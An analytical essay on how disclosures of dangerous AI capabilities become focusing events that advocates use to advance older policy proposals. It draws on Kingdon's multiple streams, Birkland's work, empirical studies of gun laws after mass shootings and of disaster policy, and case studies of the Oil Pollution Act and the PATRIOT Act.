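# How Frontier AI Capability Disclosures Become Focusing Events for Other Policy Agendas

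## Focusing events, policy windows and what counts as a fitting response

A capability disclosure is a developer's public statement that an AI model can do something dangerous, usually with partial evidence. Suppose a company announces, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, that its newest model can find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. A government agency responds by paying programmers to repair those flaws before attackers use them, and a legislator responds by reintroducing a bill on chatbots and children. Only the agency's response addresses the danger the company disclosed, though the bill may still be a good one.

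Political scientists have long studied the same pattern after oil spills, earthquakes and terrorist attacks. A sudden event draws attention to a problem, governments become willing to act for a short while, and advocates try to get proposals they have held for years adopted before interest fades. The theory explains fairly well why certain proposals appear at such moments, but we need a separate test of whether the adopted proposal addresses the original danger.

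### How developers disclose a capability

Most disclosures concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time or those close to them. The most routine disclosure is the system card, which a developer publishes alongside a model to describe how it tested the model and what it found. Some developers have safety policies that set, in advance, a level of dangerous capability at which stricter safeguards apply. A threshold notice, which is more formal than a system card, announces that a model has reached that level or that the developer can no longer rule it out. An incident report describes something that has already happened, such as a criminal group's use of a model to break into companies. Sometimes a developer announces a model but withholds it or gives it only to selected users. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but initially withheld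 the full version for fear of misuse.

Outsiders can check some of these more easily than others. An incident usually leaves victims and logs, while almost nobody outside a company can run a model it has withheld. This matters because governments may decide while the developer still holds most of the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites as a warning the oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented critical data during important periods of policymaking. It does not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency.

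### The garbage can

*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes organisations where people have vague or inconsistent goals, do not really understand how their work produces results, and drift in and out of the meetings where decisions are made. The paper argues that the usual account of a decision, in which somebody notices a problem, draws up options and picks the best, is a poor description of many organisations, and of universities in particular.

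In such a place, they argued, four things flow more or less independently: problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities, which are occasions when people expect the organisation to decide something. A choice opportunity is the garbage can. Participants throw in whatever problems and solutions they have with them, and the outcome depends a good deal on what else is in the can at that moment. Solutions can exist before the problems they are applied to. A solution is "somebody's product", and their example is a computer, which they call "an answer actively looking for a question".

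They also built a computer simulation with ten choices, twenty problems and ten decision makers, run over twenty time periods. In each period, every problem and every decision maker's energy went to whichever open choice looked closest to completion. The organisation made a choice once the energy spent on it covered the needs of all the problems then attached. This could happen in three ways. The choice might resolve its problems. It might be made quickly, while the problems were attached to other choices ("oversight"). Or the problems might move to a more attractive choice, which let the organisation make the original one with nothing left to solve ("flight").

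Across 324 simulated situations, the organisation left an average of 1.0 of its ten choices unmade and 12.3 of its twenty problems unsolved. Lack of effort does not explain the difference, because even under the lightest load, when the organisation had three times the energy it needed to solve every problem, 45 per cent of its choices resolved none. Important choices solved problems less often than unimportant ones.

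These figures should be read cautiously because they follow from rules that the three researchers wrote themselves, drawing heavily on seven studies of universities. The simulation also left out the best-known part of the theory, the matching of particular solutions to particular problems, and used a single number for how readily solutions came along. It therefore shows how an organisation can make many decisions and solve few problems, but it does not show people attaching ready-made solutions to the wrong problems. The study of actual governments is more useful for understanding that behaviour.

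### Three streams and a window

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon applied the garbage can model to federal policymaking, which he described as three separate streams.

The problem stream holds the conditions competing for officials' attention. Statistics and feedback from existing programmes can push a condition forward. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains Kingdon's view that problems often need an extra push, called a focusing event, from a crisis, a disaster or a powerful symbol.

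The policy stream holds proposals, which Kingdon described as coming from a community of researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts who try out ideas on each other over lunch, in papers and at hearings. He compared it to the primeval soup in which life began, because ideas float about, collide and combine, and most disappear. Those that survive go through a long "softening up", in which someone drafts a proposal, hears criticism, revises the draft and proposes it again, often for years.

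The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups, and changes of government or leadership.

The streams usually develop separately. When an event draws attention to a problem, it opens a policy window, a short period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of success. A policy entrepreneur, a person or group that invests effort in advancing a proposal and waits for a chance to do so, then presents that proposal as the answer to the problem. Kingdon uses the term coupling for joining a proposal to a newly prominent problem when politics allows action. The proposal advances if politicians have a motive to accept it. If the problem, the proposal or the political motive is missing, attention fades and the window closes.

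*The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath and Wenzelburger, 2026) sets out the standard distinction between "consequential" and "doctrinal" coupling. In consequential coupling, a pressing problem comes first and somebody attaches a worked-out solution to it. In doctrinal coupling, a political opportunity, typically a new government, comes first, and an advocate uses it to promote a favoured proposal whether or not the problem is urgent. A capability disclosure would normally start the consequential kind. But a crisis also gives interest groups better access to officials, and some use that access to press for changes in other fields.

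Much of this theory rests on time pressure. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) quotes Kingdon's remark that once the window opens "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Attention jumps quickly between issues, while a workable plan for major change can take years or decades to mature. Advocates therefore, in Kingdon's words, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

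A proposal that reaches the agenda is still far from being adopted. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews this literature and describes work after Kingdon that splits his policy window in two. In the "agenda window", an entrepreneur joins a problem to a policy to produce a proposal. In the "decision window", adoption depends on the parties' relative strength, vetoes and bargaining. A flurry of bills after an AI announcement is evidence only of an agenda window.

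Signé also reports an argument that large technology companies have become "super policy entrepreneurs" who are active in every stream at once, drawing attention to some problems over others, offering their own platforms as the remedy, and lobbying. An AI developer that discloses a dangerous capability may likewise have a policy it wants adopted. Disaster research offers no close equivalent, since natural disasters such as earthquakes do not originate with an organisation that has policy goals.

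Researchers use Kingdon's framework often, but not always carefully. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) identified 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and repeats an earlier reviewer's complaint that its users share terms but not definitions. Cairney adds that Kingdon studied one very large government. In a city or a small agency, one determined person can sometimes move all three streams, so waiting for a policy window matters less. The framework is useful for knowing what to look for after an announcement, but much less useful for predicting what will pass.

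### What makes an event a focusing event

Kingdon used the term loosely. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, a 1997 study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, tightened it so that researchers could measure it. His definition, which Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, quote in full, has five parts:

- The event is sudden.
- It is relatively rare.
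- It does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm in future.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

Birkland called anything that meets these conditions a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can know beforehand whether it will move the political agenda. An AI announcement can qualify only because the third condition includes events that reveal a danger before anyone has come to harm.

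An event can be important without meeting Birkland's definition of a focusing event. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues tested COVID-19 against that definition. The pandemic was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts, and it was not confined to one region, so it did not qualify. It still had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the American press. The definition classifies events by how they arrive, so researchers have to establish separately how much policy follows.

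Birkland also noticed, as Petridou and colleagues recount, that an event suggests existing policy has failed, so participants can argue that the event would not have happened, or would have been milder, "if only" somebody had done something. Nearly every proposal that follows a disclosure includes a claim of this kind, stated or implied, and some of these claims are true.

### Fit and origin

Two questions about a response are easy to confuse. Fit is how directly a measure acts on the danger that the developer disclosed. Origin is whether somebody proposed the measure before the event or devised it in response. Since neither answer settles the other, there are four cases. For the imagined announcement about software flaws they might look like this:

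| | Acts on the danger | Does not act on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Older** | A long-standing plan to pay for repairs to free software that many companies rely on | The reintroduced bill on chatbots and children |
| **New** | A scheme that gives software makers the model's findings before anyone else sees them | A fresh requirement to label advertisements made with AI |

An analyst can judge whether a measure fits by listing the causal steps between it and the reduction in harm. Under the repair plan, the money pays programmers, the programmers fix flaws of the kind the model can find, users install the fixes, and an attacker with a similar model finds fewer ways in. Any of these steps could fail. Users are often slow to install fixes, for instance, so a legislator may need to strengthen the plan there. For the bill on chatbots and children, nobody can explain how the first step would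 lead to a reduction in this harm.

Sometimes there are steps linking an event to a proposed response, but the argument depends on one of them. Petridou and colleagues cite research on how George W. Bush and Dick Cheney used the political climate after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to argue for invading Iraq. Justifying the invasion as a response to those attacks required a firm link between Saddam Hussein and al-Qaeda, which Bush and Cheney asserted. The 9/11 Commission later found no evidence that contacts between the two had become operational cooperation. Without that link, the invasion does not follow as a response to the attacks, however serious the other reasons for or against the war. Writing out the steps makes it much harder to get such a link accepted without scrutiny.

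Fit is a matter of degree, so "unrelated" is a word to use sparingly. An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge reach foreign countries or persons. Applied to the model in the example, it could reduce the danger if the likely attackers are abroad, if they cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere, and if the licensing works. The connection is real, but several of its steps are doubtful. Requiring developers to publish their test results would not repair anything directly, but it may help the people making repairs decide where to start. As a rough guide, a measure fits less well the more steps it needs and the more of those steps rest on guesswork.

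A policy can also be good even if it fits the event poorly. During COVID-19, health bureaucracies had to coordinate more closely, and Petridou and colleagues describe how policy entrepreneurs used the new arrangements to improve treatment for people with drug addiction. This did little against the virus but may well have been worth doing. Such a measure is a problem only when a government treats it as a sufficient response to the danger. Passing a law does not show that a response fits, either. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues warn that legislation after an event is not evidence of learning, since many such laws send more money to existing programmes without examining whether they work.

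To tell whether a measure predates an announcement, an analyst can compare the announcement's date with that of the earliest text containing the measure's working part, whether a bill, a draft regulation or a think-tank paper. Titles are unreliable because sponsors rename old bills to suit the news. When a legislator adds a new section to an old bill, each part needs its own date. Cairney points out that governments often import solutions from other political systems, partly because somebody else has already done the softening up. Such a measure is older than the event, even though it is new to the country that adopts it.

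If Kingdon is right, most measures that succeed after an event will predate it, including the fitting ones, because there is so little time to write new proposals, and a measure's age is then a poor sign of opportunism. An older proposal may well be the best response available. Critics have had years to find its faults, its sponsors know roughly what it costs, and specialists may have drafted it because they foresaw the danger. People worried about insecure software, for example, long before any AI model could exploit it.

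Hemesath and Wenzelburger list the conditions a proposal has to meet in the policy stream as technical feasibility, acceptable values, public acquiescence and affordability. Meeting them shows that a proposal could pass, and perhaps that it could do its original job, but not that it would work against a danger that emerged later. Kingdon also observed that people promote solutions partly to keep their jobs or expand their units. A proposal's age therefore counts neither for nor against it, and somebody still has to explain, step by step, how it would address the new danger.

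### When no proposal is ready

Kingdon's account implies that without a worked-out proposal, the policy window closes and little happens. Hemesath and Wenzelburger think this overlooks important cases where governments act anyway.

Their argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of ambiguity, which they illustrate with a hypothetical coastal city facing a sudden rise in sea level. At first nobody knows whether the rise is permanent, what caused it or which neighbourhoods it threatens. They call this lack of knowledge epistemic ambiguity. Once measurements come in, people argue over whether to build sea walls or restrict housing, and whether to trust the measurements. This is interpretative ambiguity, in which people have plenty of information but disagree about what it means. In their view, Kingdon's theory describes the later stage well but the earlier one badly, because specialists cannot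 build acceptance for a proposal when they know almost nothing about the problem.

If an event creates pressure to act at the earlier stage, policymakers adopt what Hemesath and Wenzelburger call an ad hoc solution, a temporary measure based on a rule of thumb. The most likely rule is precaution, which means restricting a technology until someone shows that it is safe. Policymakers may also guard against the worst case, make a symbolic gesture, or postpone the decision. Since nobody can yet tell what would work, more depends on what the public will accept and which experts it trusts. The resulting measures tend to be broad. Hemesath and Wenzelburger's examples include the European moratorium on genetically modified crops and the early regulation of nanotechnology.

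This would account for many of the new measures that follow an event, and it suggests that a disclosure about an unfamiliar danger will produce more improvisation than one about software flaws, for which repair practices are well established. It also makes the origin of a measure harder to trace, because improvisers usually write new text around an idea borrowed from another field. A broad restriction may fit the disclosed danger and still have serious drawbacks, because it also restricts much else. The theory is still mostly argument, and its authors say that they drew on selected evidence and that the hypotheses need testing.

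A measure's fit and origin do not establish whether the event caused its adoption. Causation is fairly easy to establish for a new measure that names the event in its preamble, but an older proposal might have passed anyway. Hemesath and Wenzelburger cite research on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that many people associate with Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance. That research found that worry about inconsistent rules among member states had put the law on the agenda, while the revelations added public attention and helped in the final coupling. Separating the two influences requires knowing how far the proposal had advanced before the event, who changed their position afterwards, and what reasons they gave at the time.

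## What studies of many disasters and shootings found

Comparing many events of one kind is a good way to learn how much an event adds to what governments would have done anyway. Three studies do this, using testimony before the US Congress, gun laws in American states, and disaster planning in 85 countries. They cover different stages of policymaking, from who speaks at a hearing to what a government has put into practice, so some results that seem to conflict are compatible.

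### Who talks about the disaster

Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) examined how events mobilise the two sides of a policy argument. He coded testimony at congressional hearings on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, recording whether each witness wanted policy to change or defended the status quo, and whether they spoke about a specific event. If a disaster is useful to people who want change, they should bring it up more often than their opponents do.

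Advocates of policy change were more likely than defenders of existing policy to discuss a specific earthquake or oil spill, but less likely to discuss a specific nuclear accident. A plausible explanation is that nuclear power already had organised opponents and defenders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Opponents had many other arguments, such as reactor costs and waste, while the industry had to explain what had gone wrong.

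Nobody can prevent earthquakes or hurricanes, but sturdier buildings limit the damage from both. Earthquakes, however, had an organised coalition of seismologists, engineers and public officials and, since 1977, a federal programme to reduce losses. After an earthquake, these people could explain the damage to Congress and propose measures for the next one. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress responded to them mostly by funding relief for the places already hit.

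The contrast suggests that an expert coalition affects how well a response addresses the problem, as well as how large it is. Relief helps people harmed by the storm, who may need it badly, but rebuilding a house to the old standard on the same site leaves it as exposed as before. Still, two hazards are weak evidence for a general rule. Hurricanes come every year and with some warning, so each one is less of a shock, which may also help explain why they prompted so little reform.

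Testimony has its own weaknesses as evidence. Committee leaders choose the witnesses, so a hearing full of reformers may reflect what the chair already wanted. A single disaster can also account for a lot of testimony, as the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989 presumably did, so a long list of witnesses may represent only a few events. The coding also shows only who chose to discuss an event, not what Congress then enacted.

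### Gun laws after mass shootings

Mass shootings allow a stricter test because there are many of them and, as *Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf 2021) found, they are largely random after adjusting for population. If so, a state that has a mass shooting in a given year is otherwise much like one that doesn't, and a difference in lawmaking afterwards is probably due to the shooting.

In *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020) relied on this to estimate how legislatures respond. Their working paper (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) describes the method in detail. They counted an incident as a mass shooting if the attacker killed at least four people, at least three of whom were neither relatives nor romantic partners, and if it had no connection with gangs, drugs or other crime. They then collected the 20,409 firearm bills that legislators introduced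 in all fifty states from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law.

The comparison is a difference-in-differences, meaning that the researchers compare the change in states that had a shooting with the change in the other states over the same period. Suppose legislators in one state introduce 16 firearm bills in an ordinary year and 20 in the year after a shooting, while the number elsewhere rises from 16 to 17. The shooting then gets the credit for about three of the four extra bills, since one would probably have come anyway. The full model does this for every state and year at once:

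expected bills in state *s*, year *t* = exp(α*ₛ* + λ*ₜ* + δ*ₛt* + β·Shooting*ₛ,ₜ₋₁* + γ·X*ₛ,ₜ*)

α is the state's usual level of activity, λ covers whatever happened nationwide that year, and δ is the state's own trend. X covers conditions such as unemployment and whether the legislature was in session. Shooting equals 1 if the state had a mass shooting in the previous year. The percentage effect is exp(β) − 1, so a β of 0.14 means an increase of 15 per cent.

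A mass shooting raised the number of firearm bills in the state by 15 per cent over the following year, or about 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death increased the effect by about 2.3 per cent. To test their method, the researchers assigned imaginary shootings at random to states and years without real ones. They repeated this 1,000 times and found no sign that the method tends to produce effects where none exist.

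Legislators' response to mass shootings was far out of proportion to these shootings' share of gun deaths. In slides on the same project, Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra count 940 deaths in public mass shootings among 856,897 American gun deaths between 1989 and 2014. By a rough estimate in the working paper, about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides would prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. Television coverage is a plausible reason. An hour of evening news about guns after a shooting was associated with 13 per cent more bills, but the deadliest shootings also get the most coverage, so it is hard to separate the effect of coverage from that of the death toll.

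The gun laws enacted after mass shootings depended on which party controlled the legislature. *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings*, UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the published article, reports that in the year after a shooting, Republican-controlled legislatures introduced 50 per cent more gun bills than in other years and enacted 120 per cent more laws that loosened restrictions. (The working paper's figures are 48 and 115 per cent.) Democratic-controlled legislatures introduced 11 per cent more bills, but this increase was not statistically significant. The researchers found no significant effect on the laws these legislatures enacted, or on laws that tighten restrictions in general.

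The doubling was small in absolute terms, probably about one extra loosening law per state after each shooting. The 3,199 laws work out at between two and three per state per year, including many that neither tightened nor loosened anything. The researchers also had trouble telling whether a law tightened or loosened gun rules. They paid readers to classify summaries of the laws without knowing the state, the year or the purpose of the study, and the two readers of each law agreed only 52 per cent of the time. After the researchers dropped the disputed, neutral and unclear cases, 37 per cent of the laws remained.

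The results also leave open the possibility that shootings sometimes lead to stricter laws. The estimates for tightening are imprecise, and the researchers found a significant increase in such laws under both parties after shootings with ten or more deaths, though from only 11 combinations of state and year. The design also misses any nationwide reaction, because the term for each year absorbs changes common to all states. If a massacre in Connecticut led legislators in California and Texas to write bills, the model would not attribute those bills to the massacre.

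Whether the laws that loosened gun restrictions fit the event depends on which causal steps one accepts. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, the state allowed teachers to carry guns in schools, and a Republican representative said this "allows the good guys to stop the bad". On this view, some teachers carry guns, one of them is near the attacker, and that teacher stops the attack or the prospect of being stopped deters the attacker. A supporter of stricter laws would begin earlier, with the attacker failing to get a weapon. Both sides can make an "if only" claim about the same deaths. Luca and his co-authors do not test which claim is right, and they leave open whether the new laws were appropriate responses.

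The party pattern may have changed since. *Gun control fails quickly in Congress after each mass shooting* (Poliquin, 2021) notes that the movement for gun control became better funded and organised after the Sandy Hook school shooting of 2012, and that several states passed stricter laws after Parkland. UCLA Anderson Review reports that in 2020 states passed 42 laws tightening gun controls and 14 loosening them. These counts don't compare states that had shootings with states that did not, so they cannot show that shootings now have a different effect. But they are what one would expect if the outcome depends on which side is organised when the event happens, as in Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes.

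### More bills, the same votes

Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, examined whether mass shootings changed how 14,585 state legislators voted on firearm bills between 2011 and 2022. They placed each legislator on a scale from permissive to restrictive, using votes on bills that a gun-control organisation had classified. They then compared legislators who had a mass shooting in their district with legislators who never had one.

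Across 53 shootings and 90 affected legislators, the average change was 0.024 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.732. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.14 to +0.21 standard deviations, so a small average change is possible, but a large one in either direction is unlikely. School shootings and the deadliest attacks also showed no significant change, though those estimates are less certain because the groups are smaller.

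One famous case in their study shows why anecdotes can mislead. John McKinney, the Republican state senator for Newtown, helped to pass a strict gun law after the Sandy Hook massacre there, and his score moved far in the restrictive direction. But Chen and Kappelman found that shifts of that size were just as common among legislators with no shooting in their districts. Their published scores also place most of McKinney's shift in 2012, and the shooting happened on 14 December that year, so much of the shift may have come before it.

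This is compatible with the finding that shootings prompt legislation if a shooting changes what legislators vote on but not their positions. A Republican majority that already favoured looser gun laws would then get more chances to pass them. Because the two studies cover different years and only some of the same events, this explanation is an inference, though a reasonable one.

Public opinion gives politicians little reason to cross party lines. Reny, Newman and colleagues (2023), in *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy*, report a strong rise in attention. But Frey and Kirk, in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions*, found that only school shootings increased support for stricter gun permits among Republicans, while shootings in general increased it among Democrats. Party leaders may also punish dissent. One Republican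 legislator in California told Chen and Kappelman that leaders had warned that every tweet about gun control would cost a million dollars, a claim the researchers could not confirm.

These events do seem to affect elections, at least locally. Yousaf found that Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of the vote in counties where mass shootings occurred. A loss of that size matters mainly in close races, so it need not change how most legislators vote.

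### Disasters in 85 countries

The broadest of these studies, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), found that countries with more frequent or more severe disasters were not generally more likely to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk. The researchers used a database of 10,976 natural hazard events from 1970 to 2011. They used most of these events only to establish what was normal for each country, and tested the effects of the disasters from 2007 to 2011.

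To measure policy, they used reports that governments made under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 United Nations agreement on reducing disaster risk. Governments scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as setting up early warning systems. The researchers subtracted each country's average score for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015. They checked whether the change was larger in countries where disasters had been worse than usual, measured by economic losses and the number of events, deaths and people affected.

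Of the 85 countries, 63 reported progress, but countries with unusually bad years did not report more of it than others, and if anything reported slightly less. The result held for different kinds of hazard, for rich and poor countries, and for four definitions of a normal period.

An average near zero can hide large differences between countries, so this null result does not show that disasters never change policy. Chile and Japan both had economic losses far above their long-term averages, with Japan's including the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, one of the largest improvements in any country, while Japan's did not change. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, a study of two centuries of Swiss flood policy, concludes from cases like Fukushima, to which countries reacted very differently,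 that the features of an event alone cannot determine whether policy changes.

A null result also depends on what the researchers could compare. Nohrstedt and his colleagues left out nine countries that had no recorded disasters in the period, so their result is about having worse disasters than usual and does not show what would happen without any. Their design is poorly suited to finding quick reforms, which the theory predicts because policy windows are short. A government that suffered a flood in 2007 and reformed its policies in 2008 would already have reported the improvement in the first period, so the subtraction would remove it.

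Officials scored their own governments, and a one-point change could mean a new law, a new committee or an official who scored more generously. The researchers checked the scores of the two biggest improvers, Swaziland and Chile, against published accounts of what had happened there, but they could not do this for every country. They also warn that other differences between countries may be hiding a real effect.

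Null results differ in how much they can rule out. Chen and Kappelman estimate the average effect within a narrow range, so they can rule out large average effects, at least for the votes they measured. With data from 85 countries on a coarse, self-reported scale, Nohrstedt and colleagues can say with some confidence that bad disasters do not regularly lead to large improvements in the policies governments report. They can say much less about modest improvements, or about a particular country with a reform ready. Their finding still counts against the common belief that a bad enough disaster will force a government to prepare for the next one.

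### Cities, and the difference that capacity makes

A later study by the same group qualifies the result. In *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022) matched 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported taking in 2018 and 2019. They also sorted the measures by their relation to the disasters, so the study comes closer than the others to measuring fit. For example, in a region that had recently had floods but no heatwaves, flood defences counted as "specific" and heatwave preparations as "expansive".

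Specific measures made up 47 per cent of the total, expansive ones 17 per cent, and general preparations such as evacuation plans 16 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent dealt with other environmental and social matters. A city on a flood plain will work on flood defences whether or not it flooded last year, so the 47 per cent should not be read as the share of responses that fit a disaster. In a simple comparison, cities in regions with more disasters took more specific measures. That link disappeared once the researchers allowed for city size, the time since the last disaster and features of national government such as political stability.

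The researchers still found that larger economic losses led to more measures against the same hazard in countries with stable politics and civil services that appoint people on merit. They found no such effect where stability and merit were low. The number of deaths made little difference anywhere. Recent disasters had more effect than older ones, which fits the idea of a short policy window.

Wealth may partly explain the finding about good government, because 227 of the 229 cities in the most stable countries were in high-income countries, which have more property to lose and more money to spend on protecting it. The data also don't show when cities first adopted their measures, so some "responses" may predate the disasters. Nohrstedt and colleagues say that disasters explain only a small part of the differences in what the cities did. But the study suggests that the 85-country average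 might be close to zero because disasters prompt action mainly where governments have the means to act.

### Crises in general

Recent research on other kinds of crisis has reached similar conclusions. *Policymaking in times of crisis* (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, 2025) introduces 14 studies, mostly of European countries and the United States, on subjects including the pandemic, migration and the war in Ukraine. It concludes that policymaking in a crisis may not be so different from policymaking in normal times, with problems only loosely connected to solutions.

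Several studies help explain why. A study of 21 years of Israeli cabinet meetings found that prime ministers rarely changed the agenda at the last minute during national crises, apparently because the coalition parties had already negotiated it. Another found that European governments responded to the eurozone debt crisis largely with austerity and to the pandemic largely with investment, and that the size and direction of the budget changes depended heavily on domestic politics and European Union rules. But a comparison of 80 countries during COVID-19 found that policy changed in similar bursts whether or not a country had a federal system or many parties, so a sufficiently urgent crisis may override some of the usual obstacles.

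Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont also write that policymakers use crises to enact reforms they already wanted. This claim is closer to an assumption of the field than to a finding of the 14 studies, most of which did not trace where particular proposals came from.

The same gap limits the three larger studies. Together they support the view that a dramatic event reliably brings attention, and that existing coalitions and preferences largely shape what follows. The evidence for attention comes mainly from the shootings, since the 85-country study did not measure it. The evidence for coalitions comes from Birkland's contrast and the split between Republican and Democratic legislatures. But the researchers did not date the proposals or check, law by law, whether each would reduce the harm, so we can't tell from these studies what share of the laws passed after an event had been proposed before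 it, or what share fitted it. Finding out would require examining individual laws.

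## Crisis laws built from older proposals: oil spills, terrorism and corporate fraud

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 are American statutes that were passed after a shock and are well enough documented to examine in that way. All three contain a good deal of older material. How well that material fitted the event varies between the laws, and almost as much between sections of the same law.

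### Fourteen years of oil-spill bills

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil. The bill that became the Oil Pollution Act had been introduced eight days earlier, according to a timeline by NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency. Its sponsor, Representative Walter Jones of North Carolina, had been pushing versions of it since 1975.

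*Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989) describes, with some exasperation, repeated attempts to make whoever spilled oil pay for the damage and to set up an industry-financed fund for costs beyond that. Jones's committee approved a bill in every Congress, and in five of those Congresses the full House passed one. The main obstacle was disagreement over whether federal law should override state oil spill laws. Supporters of a single standard argued that it would speed up the response to the next disaster, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws*. Opponents wanted states to stay free to set stricter rules.

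Congress had not settled this even after bigger spills. The Amoco Cadiz lost 68 million gallons off Brittany in 1978, and the Ixtoc I well in the Gulf of Mexico lost at least 125 million from June 1979, both while a bill was before Congress. By 1980, Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on buried chemical waste, had turned Congress's attention to hazardous waste. That year supporters of the oil bill attached their provisions to the waste bill, but negotiators for the two chambers dropped them. The waste law also took over the oil fund's nickname, Superfund. A focusing event can evidently push aside a proposal that was ready for another problem.

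Birkland credits public outrage at the visible damage from the Exxon Valdez with ending the deadlock. Even so, the law took 17 months. The Senate passed a bill in August 1989 and the House in November, but Crow (1990), in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, reported that talks on a joint text had made little progress by the following June, when new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston added pressure. Supporters of a single standard gave way in the old dispute over state liability laws. Jones's committee had voted 26 to 16 in June 1989 to override those laws, but the full House voted to let states keep them, and the final text let them do so too. The House approved that text by 360 votes to none, as Voteview's *101st Congress > House > Vote 671* records. The spill added no new idea on this point and probably just made it too embarrassing to block a bill over it.

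The older proposals on liability bore directly on the problem. Before the Act, a ship's owner normally owed the federal government cleanup costs only up to $150 per gross ton, a measure of the ship's volume. For a tanker of 95,000 gross tons, about the size of the Exxon Valdez, that limit was roughly $14 million. Exxon had spent over $200 million by the summer of 1989, when the main federal cleanup fund held $7.3 million. (A separate fund for oil from the Alaskan pipeline would pay claims up to $100 million per spill.) The Act raised the limit for large tankers to $1,200 per gross ton, or $114 million for the same ship, and removed it where gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill. A new fund, financed by a tax on oil, pays costs above the limit, up to $1 billion per spill. An owner who faces a bigger bill takes more care, and the fund pays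 cleanup crews and fishermen even if the owner can't.

A double hull does more to keep the oil in the ship. It has a second steel skin inside the first, with an empty space between them, so a rock that tears the outer skin may leave the cargo tanks intact. The Exxon Valdez had a single hull. This idea also predated the spill, as American delegates had proposed double bottoms for tankers at international conferences in the 1970s, without success. The Act required double hulls on new tankers and phased out most single-hulled ones between 1995 and 2015.

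Later evidence suggests that the double-hull rule works, especially for tankers. Yip, Talley and Jin estimated in 2011 that double hulls cut the average size of a spill by 62 per cent in tanker accidents and 20 per cent in barge accidents. The International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation counted about 25 large tanker spills a year worldwide in the 1970s, 9 in the 1980s and fewer than 2 in the 2010s. The Act accounts for only part of this decline, because much of it came before the Act and other countries agreed on their own double-hull rules in 1992.

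Some of the Act had no bearing on tankers in Alaska. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute's *1990 Oil Spill Bill* (1990) lists a temporary ban on drilling off North Carolina, Jones's own state. Reusing old text can also mean reusing old numbers. The Act limited an offshore platform's liability for damages, apart from cleanup costs, to $75 million, the same figure as in Jones's 1981 bill. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, when a BP well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months, that limit was so obviously too low that BP waived it.

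### Surveillance powers after September 11

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The Justice Department drafted the bill quickly partly because officials had already asked for several of the surveillance powers.

In 2000, for example, the Clinton administration asked Congress to extend the law on pen registers, which record the numbers a telephone dials but not the conversation, to internet traffic and to make a single court's order valid nationwide. Congress did not pass the proposal, but the PATRIOT Act made both changes in 2001. The Act also extended roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, to intelligence investigations. They had been legal in criminal cases since 1986. Both powers fit the danger reasonably well, since terrorists use email and change phones, but that doesn't mean either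 would have exposed the September 11 plot.

The part of the Act that best fit the attacks changed the rules separating intelligence agents from criminal investigators. Until 2001, the government could get a warrant from the special court for intelligence surveillance only if foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of the surveillance. Officials had come to treat this as a reason to keep the two groups apart. The Act changed the wording to "a significant purpose" and made it easier for the groups to share information. The 9/11 Commission later found that confusion about the sharing rules had hampered the search for two of the hijackers in the weeks before the attacks. The change therefore addressed a real problem, but the Commission also found that agents had misunderstood the existing rules, so better training might have solved much of it.

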